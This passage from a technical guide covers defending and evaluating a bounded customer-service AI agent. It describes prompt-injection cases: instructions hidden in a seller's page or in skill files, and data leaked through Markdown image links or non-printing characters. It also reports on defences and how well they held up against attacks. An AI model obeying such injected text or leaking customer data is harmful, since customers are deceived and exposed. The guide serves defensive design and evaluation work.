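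Each team tested its own system, mostly against attacks not designed to defeat it. The PACE researchers also ran a small search for attacks adapted to their defence. It succeeded in 21 of 30 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate of such attacks against PACE could still be as high as 11%.

Attacks spread over several steps remain a serious problem. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of such attacks, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate with Qwen3-max from 76.3% to 29.4%. An attacker can scatter instructions over several records so that a harmful action looks necessary for the task, and the reviewing model may then approve it.

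Checking arguments against the user's request also fails if the request contains the attacker's data. In another ToolFence test, the code rejected 280 of 285 unauthorised calls. The other five came from a task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's.

Before the first tool call in *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the user confirms rules about which commands, files and network destinations the agent may use. If a later call fits none of the rules, the software asks the user. ClawGuard stopped every attack on three benchmarks, including AgentDojo, but the models already resisted at least 92.8% of these attacks without it. A harder test hid attacks in skill files, which contain instructions that extend what an agent can do. ClawGuard raised the share of these attacks stopped from 56.7% to 86.7%. Asking the user can fail, because people who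 see many permission requests tend to approve nearly all of them.

When any of these systems rejects a call, its message to the model should not repeat the rejected text, because the message could then pass an injected instruction to a planner that isn't supposed to read untrusted text. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), the planning model receives only a fixed reason that quotes no content.

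If a customer only wants to know the deadline, the agent has no reason to act after reading the seller's page, so the shop doesn't need per-action authorisation. Withdrawing every tool at that point is simpler and doesn't depend on a correct list of permissions.

### The answer as a remaining channel

A model without tools in its final call can still do harm through the text it writes. For example, the seller's page could contain an instruction to tell the customer that returns require phoning an expensive number. The customer would read this in the shop's own chat window and have little reason to doubt it.

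The answer can also leak data. Many chat programs accept Markdown, a plain-text notation that can define links and images. To display an image, the customer's browser requests it from the address in the answer. If injected text has made the model add the customer's phone number to that address, the request sends the number to whoever runs the server. This requires no tool call from the agent and no click from the customer. A link can leak data in the same way, but only if the customer follows it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list both routes among the risks for customer service chatbots. They also warn that an agent drafting an email can encode private data in non-printing characters, which a person reviewing the draft won't see.

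An instruction in the seller's page that has no effect during the final call can still cause harm later. If the customer asks a follow-up question, the software may give the model its tools back while the page is still in the conversation, and the instruction could then trigger an action. Another agent that reads the answer could also follow an instruction copied into it.

The shop can use a different control for each of these routes.

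| Route | Control | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Display no images from the answer | Harm through the text itself |
| Links | Let the model choose from a numbered list of pages, and have code insert the address | A link to the wrong page on the list |
| Private data | Give the final call only the fields it needs, and remove non-printing characters | Misuse of the fields it did receive |
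| False or manipulative wording | Have code write the sentence from values in a fixed format | A false value in the right format |
| Later calls | Remove untrusted results, and answers based on them, before restoring the tools | Follow-up questions that lack some context |

The software should check a link's complete address, not just the website's name, because a permitted site may forward visitors elsewhere. Foerster and colleagues got past a link check by routing their attack through harmless intermediate sites.

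Limiting what the final call reads is especially effective against leaks, because the model can't reveal a phone number it never received. Software can also check the final answer for private data. PACE puts the answer through the same checks as a tool call and treats it as unsafe if protected data has influenced it. The software searches for known secrets in their original form and in several standard encodings, so it can miss a secret that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces.

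Fixed wording works well for the deadline. A quarantined model extracts a number of days, code checks that the number is within a plausible range, and a template adds the dates. The template can also name the seller as the source, so the customer doesn't mistake the seller's claim for the shop's own policy.

Answering a question about opened goods may take several sentences that no template can supply, in which case the model has to write freely from the seller's page. Comparing its answer with the retrieved text would catch a phone number the model invented, but not one the seller put on the page.

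## Checking the answer against the retrieved data

Suppose the model writes this in its final call on 20 November: "Your order arrived on 3 November. We accept returns for 30 days after delivery, so you have 13 days left. We refund returns within five days." The order record and the policy passage support everything except the last sentence, because neither includes a refund time. The model may have added the five days because many shops promise something similar.

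Software can catch that sentence by checking each claim against the tool results before the customer sees the answer. A designer can also run the check over a few hundred logged answers to see whether a limit on calls, tools or evidence has made the answers better or worse.

### Checking one answer

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that can each be true or false. A greeting or "keep your receipt" is not a claim.
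2. Find the passages in this run's tool results that bear on each claim.
3. Test whether those passages support the claim, including its dates, units and conditions.
4. Recompute in code any value that the model derived, such as a deadline or a total.
5. Release the answer if every claim passes. Otherwise repair or remove the failed claims, or abstain.

The first three steps usually need another language model, called a judge. The judge's prompt in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, has five labels for a citation: supported, partial, contradicted, insufficient material and not cited. A citation is "partial" if the source supports only one part of the claim, and a page that failed to load does not count as a contradiction. Several passages can support a claim together, but the judge must not supply a missing premise. For example, if the policy passage gives 30 days for returns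 and doesn't mention opened goods, it only partly supports "you can return the opened box for 30 days".

The prompt also tells the judge to ignore instructions inside sources. The judge may still follow those instructions, so a shop should give it no tools and accept only a label from the list as its output.

For the returns answer, the check gives these results:

| Claim | Evidence from this run | Result |
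|---|---|---|
| The order arrived on 3 November | Delivery date in the order record | Supported |
| The shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery | Policy passage | Supported |
| 13 days are left | 3 November + 30 days = 3 December, which is 13 days after 20 November | Supported by calculation |
| The shop refunds returns within five days | None | Not supported |

The support score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of checkable claims, here 3/4, or 0.75. Khatchadourian defines the same fraction and lists what a designer must settle before using it: how to extract claims, how much numerical error to tolerate, when several pieces of evidence jointly support a claim, and what to do with claims the judge can't resolve.

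The way the judge splits an answer into claims can by itself change the score. If the answer also gave the date 3 December and the judge counted it as a separate claim, the score would rise to 4/5, although the customer would still read the same unsupported promise. The scores of two designs are comparable only if the judge splits their answers the same way.

The software shouldn't decide what to do with an answer from the score alone. A rule that released everything scoring at least 0.75 would release this answer, but also one whose only unsupported claim was the deadline. Here the software can delete the sentence about refunds, because the rest still answers the question. If the model had written "14 days left", the software could change 14 to 13. If the policy search had returned nothing, the return period and the days left would both be unsupported, and the agent should give the delivery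 date and abstain on the deadline. A repair that needs another model call has to fit the budget, and the software should check the new text, since a rewrite can add claims.

An average over all claims can also hide problems in the claims that matter most. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) checked answers from four systems that store and retrieve memories of past conversations. Between 89.6% and 93.3% of all claims had support, but the systems scored only 75.8% to 82.3% on a measure restricted to the claims that made up the final answer. The explanations around the answer had raised the average. The shop should therefore report how often the deadline is supported, separately from the overall score.

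### Why matching words and numbers is not enough

Code can do a simpler check without a judge. In *AgentLTL* (2026), an answer counts as grounded if every identifier, file path and number in it appears somewhere in the tool outputs. The check takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. It suits the paper's test questions, which ask where a function or class is defined in a code repository.

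The returns answer shows that the rule can reject correct claims and accept wrong ones. It rejects the correct "13 days" because the model calculated that number and no tool returned it. It misses "five days" unless the code also converts number words to digits. It would also accept "we refund returns within 30 days" because 30 appears in the policy passage.

Khatchadourian gives a similar example from finance. An output states that an account exceeded its limit, and the evidence contains the same account, balance and limit. Those matches don't establish whether the balance was above or below the limit. Conversely, the evidence can fully support a paraphrase that shares few words with it.

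An answer can also use a number that appears in the retrieved data but refers to something else. Suppose the order record lists a dispatch date of 31 October and a different delivery date. The answer "Your order arrived on 31 October" would be wrong, but it would pass a check that only searches the record for a matching date. For structured records, code can catch this error by comparing the claimed delivery date with the delivery-date field alone.

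*Beyond fabrication* (2026) studied misattributed numbers in papers written by AI research agents. People labelled 53 claims as untraceable to the agents' records, and in 47 of them the number came from the wrong source. A judge using Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of the 53, all from the wrong-source group. A stricter, code-based checker certified only about half of the claims that people could trace. On a held-out set, people could trace 51 of the 52 claims that both the judge and the checker accepted. The paper recommends letting the code certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review.

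An answer can also match the retrieved data and still be wrong. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) points out that even a signed record of a tool's output remains valid when the underlying data is wrong. So the returns answer would still score 3/4 if its 30-day figure came from an outdated page. A test therefore needs a separate correctness label from a source other than the agent's tools, such as the staff who set the policy.

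### Answers with nothing to check

The answer "Please see our returns page" makes no factual claim about the order, so its support score is 0/0, which is undefined. AgentLTL's rule would pass it automatically, because it contains no number or identifier that could fail to match. Khatchadourian recommends reporting such answers as having no checkable claims instead of giving them a perfect score.

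How the designer scores answers with nothing to check can change a comparison. Suppose six answers each score 0.75 and four have nothing to check. Counting the four as perfect gives an average of 0.85. Leaving them out gives 0.75 but hides that four customers learned nothing. The designer should report 0.75 over six answers and state that four more were uncheckable, because otherwise a limit that made the model vaguer would appear to make it more faithful.

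An abstention often contains a claim that can be checked. Under the grading prompt in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), a truthful report of a tool error or an empty result counts as grounded. For example, "The search found no return policy" is supported if the search came back empty, and false if it returned the policy page. But a supported abstention should still count as an abstention, because otherwise an agent that always declined could earn a perfect average score.

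### Scoring rules in three projects

Before borrowing a scoring rule from a research paper, designers should check how it treats unsupported extra claims and honest abstentions. Three projects from 2026 differ widely on both. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to score answers while training an agent. Khatchadourian defines a score for each claim. Gupta and colleagues score answers by matching keywords in their test of the Orbit AI agent.

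| | Yue and colleagues | Khatchadourian | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule examines | The whole answer | Each checkable claim | Expected and forbidden values |
| The unsupported refund promise | The answer's reward falls from 1.5 to 0 | The score falls to 3/4 | No effect unless the rules forbid that value |
| An answer with no claims from tools | Faithful | Reported separately | Left out of the average if there is no evidence to evaluate |
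| An honest abstention after the tools fail | −0.5 | No separate rule | Full marks if the question is labelled unanswerable and the scorer recognises the wording |

Yue and colleagues' judge checks whether the answer completes the task correctly (quality), whether the tool results support its claims (faithfulness), and whether those results contain enough evidence for the task (utility). Only a full "yes" counts as a pass. The answer earns 1.5 if it passes all three checks and 0.5 if it is faithful but fails one of the other two. It earns 0 if the evidence was sufficient but some claims lack support. Everything else, including a missing answer, earns −0.5.

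This reward gives an agent no reason to abstain. If the policy search returns nothing, "I couldn't find the return period" is faithful but incomplete and lacks evidence, so it scores −0.5, the same as an invented return period. Yue and colleagues assume that their tasks can be completed, which makes the rule reasonable for their training data. But an invented deadline does more harm than saying that none was found, so a shop whose searches sometimes fail should not use the rule unchanged.

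Khatchadourian defines the claim-level score but could not measure it, because the logs lacked the necessary data. For cases where the agent's decision changed between runs, the software had rewritten the logs with empty lists of tool outputs. The original logs had a "faithfulness_score" field, but it recorded only whether the decision matched a label prepared in advance. A designer who wants to check later whether the retrieved data supports an answer's claims has to save every tool call's arguments and full results from the start.

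Gupta and colleagues' rule is the cheapest to run and the easiest to reproduce. An answer to an answerable question earns 1 if it contains all the expected values and at least half of the required concepts, without a contradiction. It earns 0.5 if it contains at least half but not all of the expected values, and otherwise usually 0. The scorer can miss valid abstentions with unexpected wording. For example, when run without tools, Llama 3.2 declined to answer two unanswerable questions and got no credit for either. Correcting the rules changed the marks for two of Gemini's answers and raised its score on the 80 main test questions from 83.75% to 86.25%. The wording of the rules should therefore be final before anyone reads the test answers.

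The faithfulness averages that Gupta and colleagues report cover different questions. Gemini's score of 1.00 without any tools covers only the 20 unanswerable questions, where declining was enough, while its score of 0.90 as a full agent covers all 100. The lower score therefore doesn't show that tools made Gemini less faithful, and Gupta and colleagues warn readers not to compare the two.

### How often judges agree with people

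Automatic judges often agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, though this can be less reassuring than it sounds. In *EJAI* (2026), a study of an AI system for questions about data centers and the environment, four researchers working in pairs labeled 185 claims. The researchers agreed with each other 88.6% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with their labels 90.0% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 85.1%.

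GPT-4o is the better judge by that measure, but people marked only 9.5% of claims as unsupported, so a judge that accepted every claim would have matched 90.5% of the human labels. GPT-4o marked 3.8% of claims as unsupported, and GPT-6 Astra marked 13.5%. For a shop that wants to stop invented promises, GPT-6 Astra may be the better choice because it is stricter, despite its lower agreement with people.

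*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested whether models could support clinical claims with exact quotations. On 70 cases, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.85 between two people and 0.81 to 0.86 between the main judging model and each person. Two other judging models agreed less closely with the main one, at 0.79 and 0.65. The results also depended heavily on the definition of support. For most models, the quotations at least partially supported the vast majority of cited claims, but the share they fully supported ranged from 33.8% to 79.0% across models.

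The choice of judge, and even of human annotator, can change the result. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several judges with one person's labels for 492 summary sentences. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges agreed with one annotator on 90.1% to 95.0% of claims and with another on 80.4% to 90.2%. The two annotators labelled different samples, so some of the gap may come from the claims rather than the annotators. One judge, GPT-5.2, was also stricter and rejected 12 claims that the second annotator had labelled supported.

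Whole answers are harder to judge. Yue and colleagues compared their judge with human labels for 100 runs and found 89% agreement on quality, 83% on faithfulness and 81% on whether the evidence was sufficient. When an answer must pass several checks, the judge can make a mistake on any of them. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a model to grade proposed repairs for failed searches, each against a list of three to five requirements. The model agreed with a person on 91.6% of the 872 individual requirements but on only 82.5% of the 200 overall verdicts.

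Before relying on a judge, a shop should label a sample of its own claims and measure missed errors separately from false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the judge catches 64 of them but also rejects 30 supported claims. It flags 94 claims in total, so it estimates that 9.4% are unsupported, which is close to the true 10%. That may be good enough for tracking an average, but if the shop used the judge to filter individual answers, it would let 36 unsupported claims through and remove 30 supported ones. Unsupported claims are usually rare, so the sample should include extra examples of them, perhaps made by changing a date or adding a promise to a good answer.

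### Checking that cited addresses exist

A citation can fail because its web address does not work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested web addresses cited by ten models and agents, most of them from 2025. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses returned an error or no connection. The researchers looked up each of these in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed. They classified addresses without a copy as invented, and these made up 3% to 13% of all addresses. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may have existed.

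Google's deep research agent cited about 113 web addresses per question, but 13.3% of them were invented, the highest rate. OpenAI's agent cited about 41 per question, and 3.5% were invented.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool for checking addresses and let them correct their answers. The share of addresses that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, largely because websites blocked automated visits or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final addresses were still not live. With a model like that, code should delete the flagged addresses itself.

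A bounded agent allows a stricter check that code can run without web access. Every address in the final answer should match, in full, one that a tool returned during the same run. Neither check shows that the cited page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) has a separate test for citations whose page exists and is on the right topic but does not support the specific claim. A link to the shop's real returns page would pass both address checks and still not justify the promise of a refund within five days.

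### Testing a bound

The claim-level check becomes more useful when a designer applies it to the same questions under different limits. Four designs make a good basic comparison:

- an open loop, with a cap so high that runs rarely reach it
- a lower cap that ends the run with no final call
- the same lower cap followed by a forced final answer
- a fixed plan, with all lookups chosen in advance

The model, tools and questions should stay the same. The set should include runs with failed tool results and questions that the shop's data can't answer, much as UrbanEval includes requests that lack an essential detail. If the agent writes a status line, abstentions are easier to count.

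Tool data can change between runs, so Khatchadourian suggests freezing the environment if the aim is to isolate the agent's behaviour. A fixed list of recorded responses is not enough, because an agent under a different limit may make a call that the recording doesn't cover. The test software needs a rule for such calls and must reset any simulated records that the agent changes.

Each design also needs the same number of runs per question. In Khatchadourian's illustration, a system gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Three runs all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73%, but eight runs all agree with probability of only 43%. A design run eight times per question would therefore look less consistent than one run three times, even if they behaved identically.

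Every run then goes into one of five groups:

- **Correct and supported:** the answer is right and the tool results support the claims it depends on.
- **Correct but unsupported:** the answer is right, but at least one of those claims came from somewhere else.
- **Wrong:** the answer is false, whether or not the tool results support it.
- **Abstained:** the agent states that it can't answer from the evidence.
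- **Unanswered:** the run ends with an error, empty text, an unfinished tool call or text that no customer could use.

The following figures are invented. They show one run of each design on 100 questions, all of which the shop's data can answer.

| Outcome (invented figures) | Open loop | Cap, no final call | Cap, forced final answer | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and supported | 68 | 60 | 66 | 62 |
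| Correct but unsupported | 6 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Wrong | 12 | 8 | 14 | 13 |
| Abstained | 8 | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| Unanswered | 6 | 22 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The two capped designs differ only after the cap, so the designer can use the same runs for both and add the final call to the 22 that ended without an answer. In this example, forcing an answer in those 22 runs produces six correct answers supported by the evidence, five correct but unsupported answers, six wrong answers and four abstentions, while one run still has no answer. Counting only correct answers would show a gain of 11, but would miss that five of them are unsupported and that six customers now get a wrong answer instead of an error message. The shop might strengthen the instruction to abstain in the final call and run the 22 cases again.

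Leaving out the runs without an answer would reverse the comparison. Over all 100 questions, the cap with no final call is right in 64% of cases and the forced final answer in 75%. Among runs that gave an answer, the first is right in 64 of 72 cases (89%) and the second in 75 of 89 (84%). The cap with no final call looks more accurate here only because this calculation leaves out the hardest questions, which that design did not answer.

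Scoring an agent only on the questions it answers can overstate its performance. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Tongyi DeepResearch was right on 84.1% of the questions it answered but on only 52.2% of all questions, because 38.0% of its runs ended without an answer. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring their system over all 1,243 failed searches in their benchmark. The system must locate each mistake, name its cause and propose an adequate repair. With GPT-5.5, it diagnosed 38.05% of the failures correctly, and 84.78% of the repairs for those cases passed, so its overall score was 32.26%.

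#### Comparing the designs question by question

Totals don't show whether two designs fail on the same questions. For the open loop and the forced final answer, the invented results might pair up like this:

| Invented figures | Forced answer correct and supported | Forced answer anything else |
|---|---|---|
| **Open loop correct and supported** | 61 | 7 |
| **Open loop anything else** | 5 | 27 |

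With the cap, the agent lost seven good answers and gained five. If the cap had no real effect, each of these 12 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 77% of the time. This test therefore provides no evidence that either design is better, but it also can't rule out a meaningful loss from the cap. Testing a few hundred more questions would help, and so would reading the seven lost cases, which may share a cause such as items from outside sellers.

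Logs from an open loop can help in choosing a cap, but the cap still has to be tested. The study of search agents estimated from complete runs that stopping after 20 searches would have kept 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers. This estimate assumes that an agent stopped early would have given the same answer as in its full run, and the researchers note that a real cut-off may do worse.

### Evidence never found and evidence not used

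When an agent gives a wrong answer or none at all, it may never have retrieved the necessary evidence, in which case a better final call can't help. Or it may have retrieved the evidence and failed to use it, in which case more searching is likely to be wasted.

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, published in August 2026, separated failures to retrieve evidence from failures to use it for six open-weight agents on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. Human annotators had already marked the documents from which a reader could derive each answer. The researchers called a failure a retrieval gap if the agent had retrieved none of these documents, and a utilization gap if it had retrieved at least one. Runs that ended without an answer counted as failures.

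For five of the six agents, retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of failures. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, 52.0% of failures were utilization gaps. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same overall accuracy (69.2% and 68.6%) but needed different improvements.

On each of 366 questions, some agents found a document with the answer and others did not. Those that found one were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't. This suggests that the agents could rarely answer these questions from memory.

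The division between the two gaps isn't sharp, because some answers need several documents. For gpt-oss-120b, 43.2% of the utilization gaps were runs that had found only some of the marked documents, so the split understates its retrieval problem. Some utilization gaps may also be scoring problems. For three agents, 18% to 20% of the answers marked wrong closely resembled the reference answer or included similar text along with extra material. The researchers measured this by comparing strings, which can't distinguish a badly formatted right answer from a wrong name with similar spelling, so a person should read a sample of these answers.

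Finding the evidence doesn't guarantee a right answer either. GPT-4o answered 87.5% of the questions correctly when it was given the relevant documents directly, while the six agents averaged 59.5% with their own searches. The difference reflects both better evidence and a different reader, and a current model might do better than GPT-4o with the same documents.

Unanswered runs should be counted separately. When the researchers excluded them, retrieval gaps fell from 48.0% to 24.4% of Kimi K2.6's failures. These figures imply that about two thirds of its unanswered runs had found no document with the answer. If the model were forced to give a final answer in those runs, it should mostly abstain, and many confident answers would suggest that it was guessing.

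Liang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about search failures. Their annotators assigned each of the 1,243 failures to a single cause, the earliest decisive mistake. Only 22.8% happened because the agent never searched for or opened the necessary evidence. The most common cause, at 27.2%, was poor handling of candidate answers, such as settling too early on one that matched only some of the clues.

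The two studies measured different things. Liang and colleagues excluded runs without a gradable answer and failures that annotators couldn't explain from the record. They also labelled the first mistake rather than whether the agent ever retrieved the evidence. The correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 25.0% of the failures they studied, so many agents that mishandled their candidates may never have retrieved the answer. But word-for-word matching misses paraphrases, so the answer was probably available in more than 25.0% of cases.

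The shop can easily record this distinction. It can label each test question with the identifiers of the order record and policy page needed to answer it, and code can look for those identifiers at two points in a failed run.

| Where the needed record or page appears | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| In no tool result | Retrieval | Better search terms, another lookup or a higher cap |
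| In a tool result but not in the final call's input | Selection | Longer excerpts, or a fix for results cut short |
| In the final call's input | Use of the evidence | A clearer final instruction, a calculation in code or another model |

Systems with several agents need more checkpoints, as in Hirsch and colleagues' method of tracing an error to the agent that introduced it.

Changing the cap will probably change the mix of failures. Across the eight agents in Liang and colleagues' benchmark, the median number of tool calls in a failed run ranged from 5 to 75. Failures to look for the evidence made up 29% to 33% of failures for the agents that searched least and 16% to 19% for those that searched most. The heavy searchers more often mishandled candidates or accepted an answer that broke one of the question's conditions. The agents also differed in other ways, so this is not a direct test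 of a cap. But if the shop raises its cap and accuracy stays flat, it should compare the causes of failure before and after, because the agent may be missing fewer policy pages but overlooking the exception for sale items more often.
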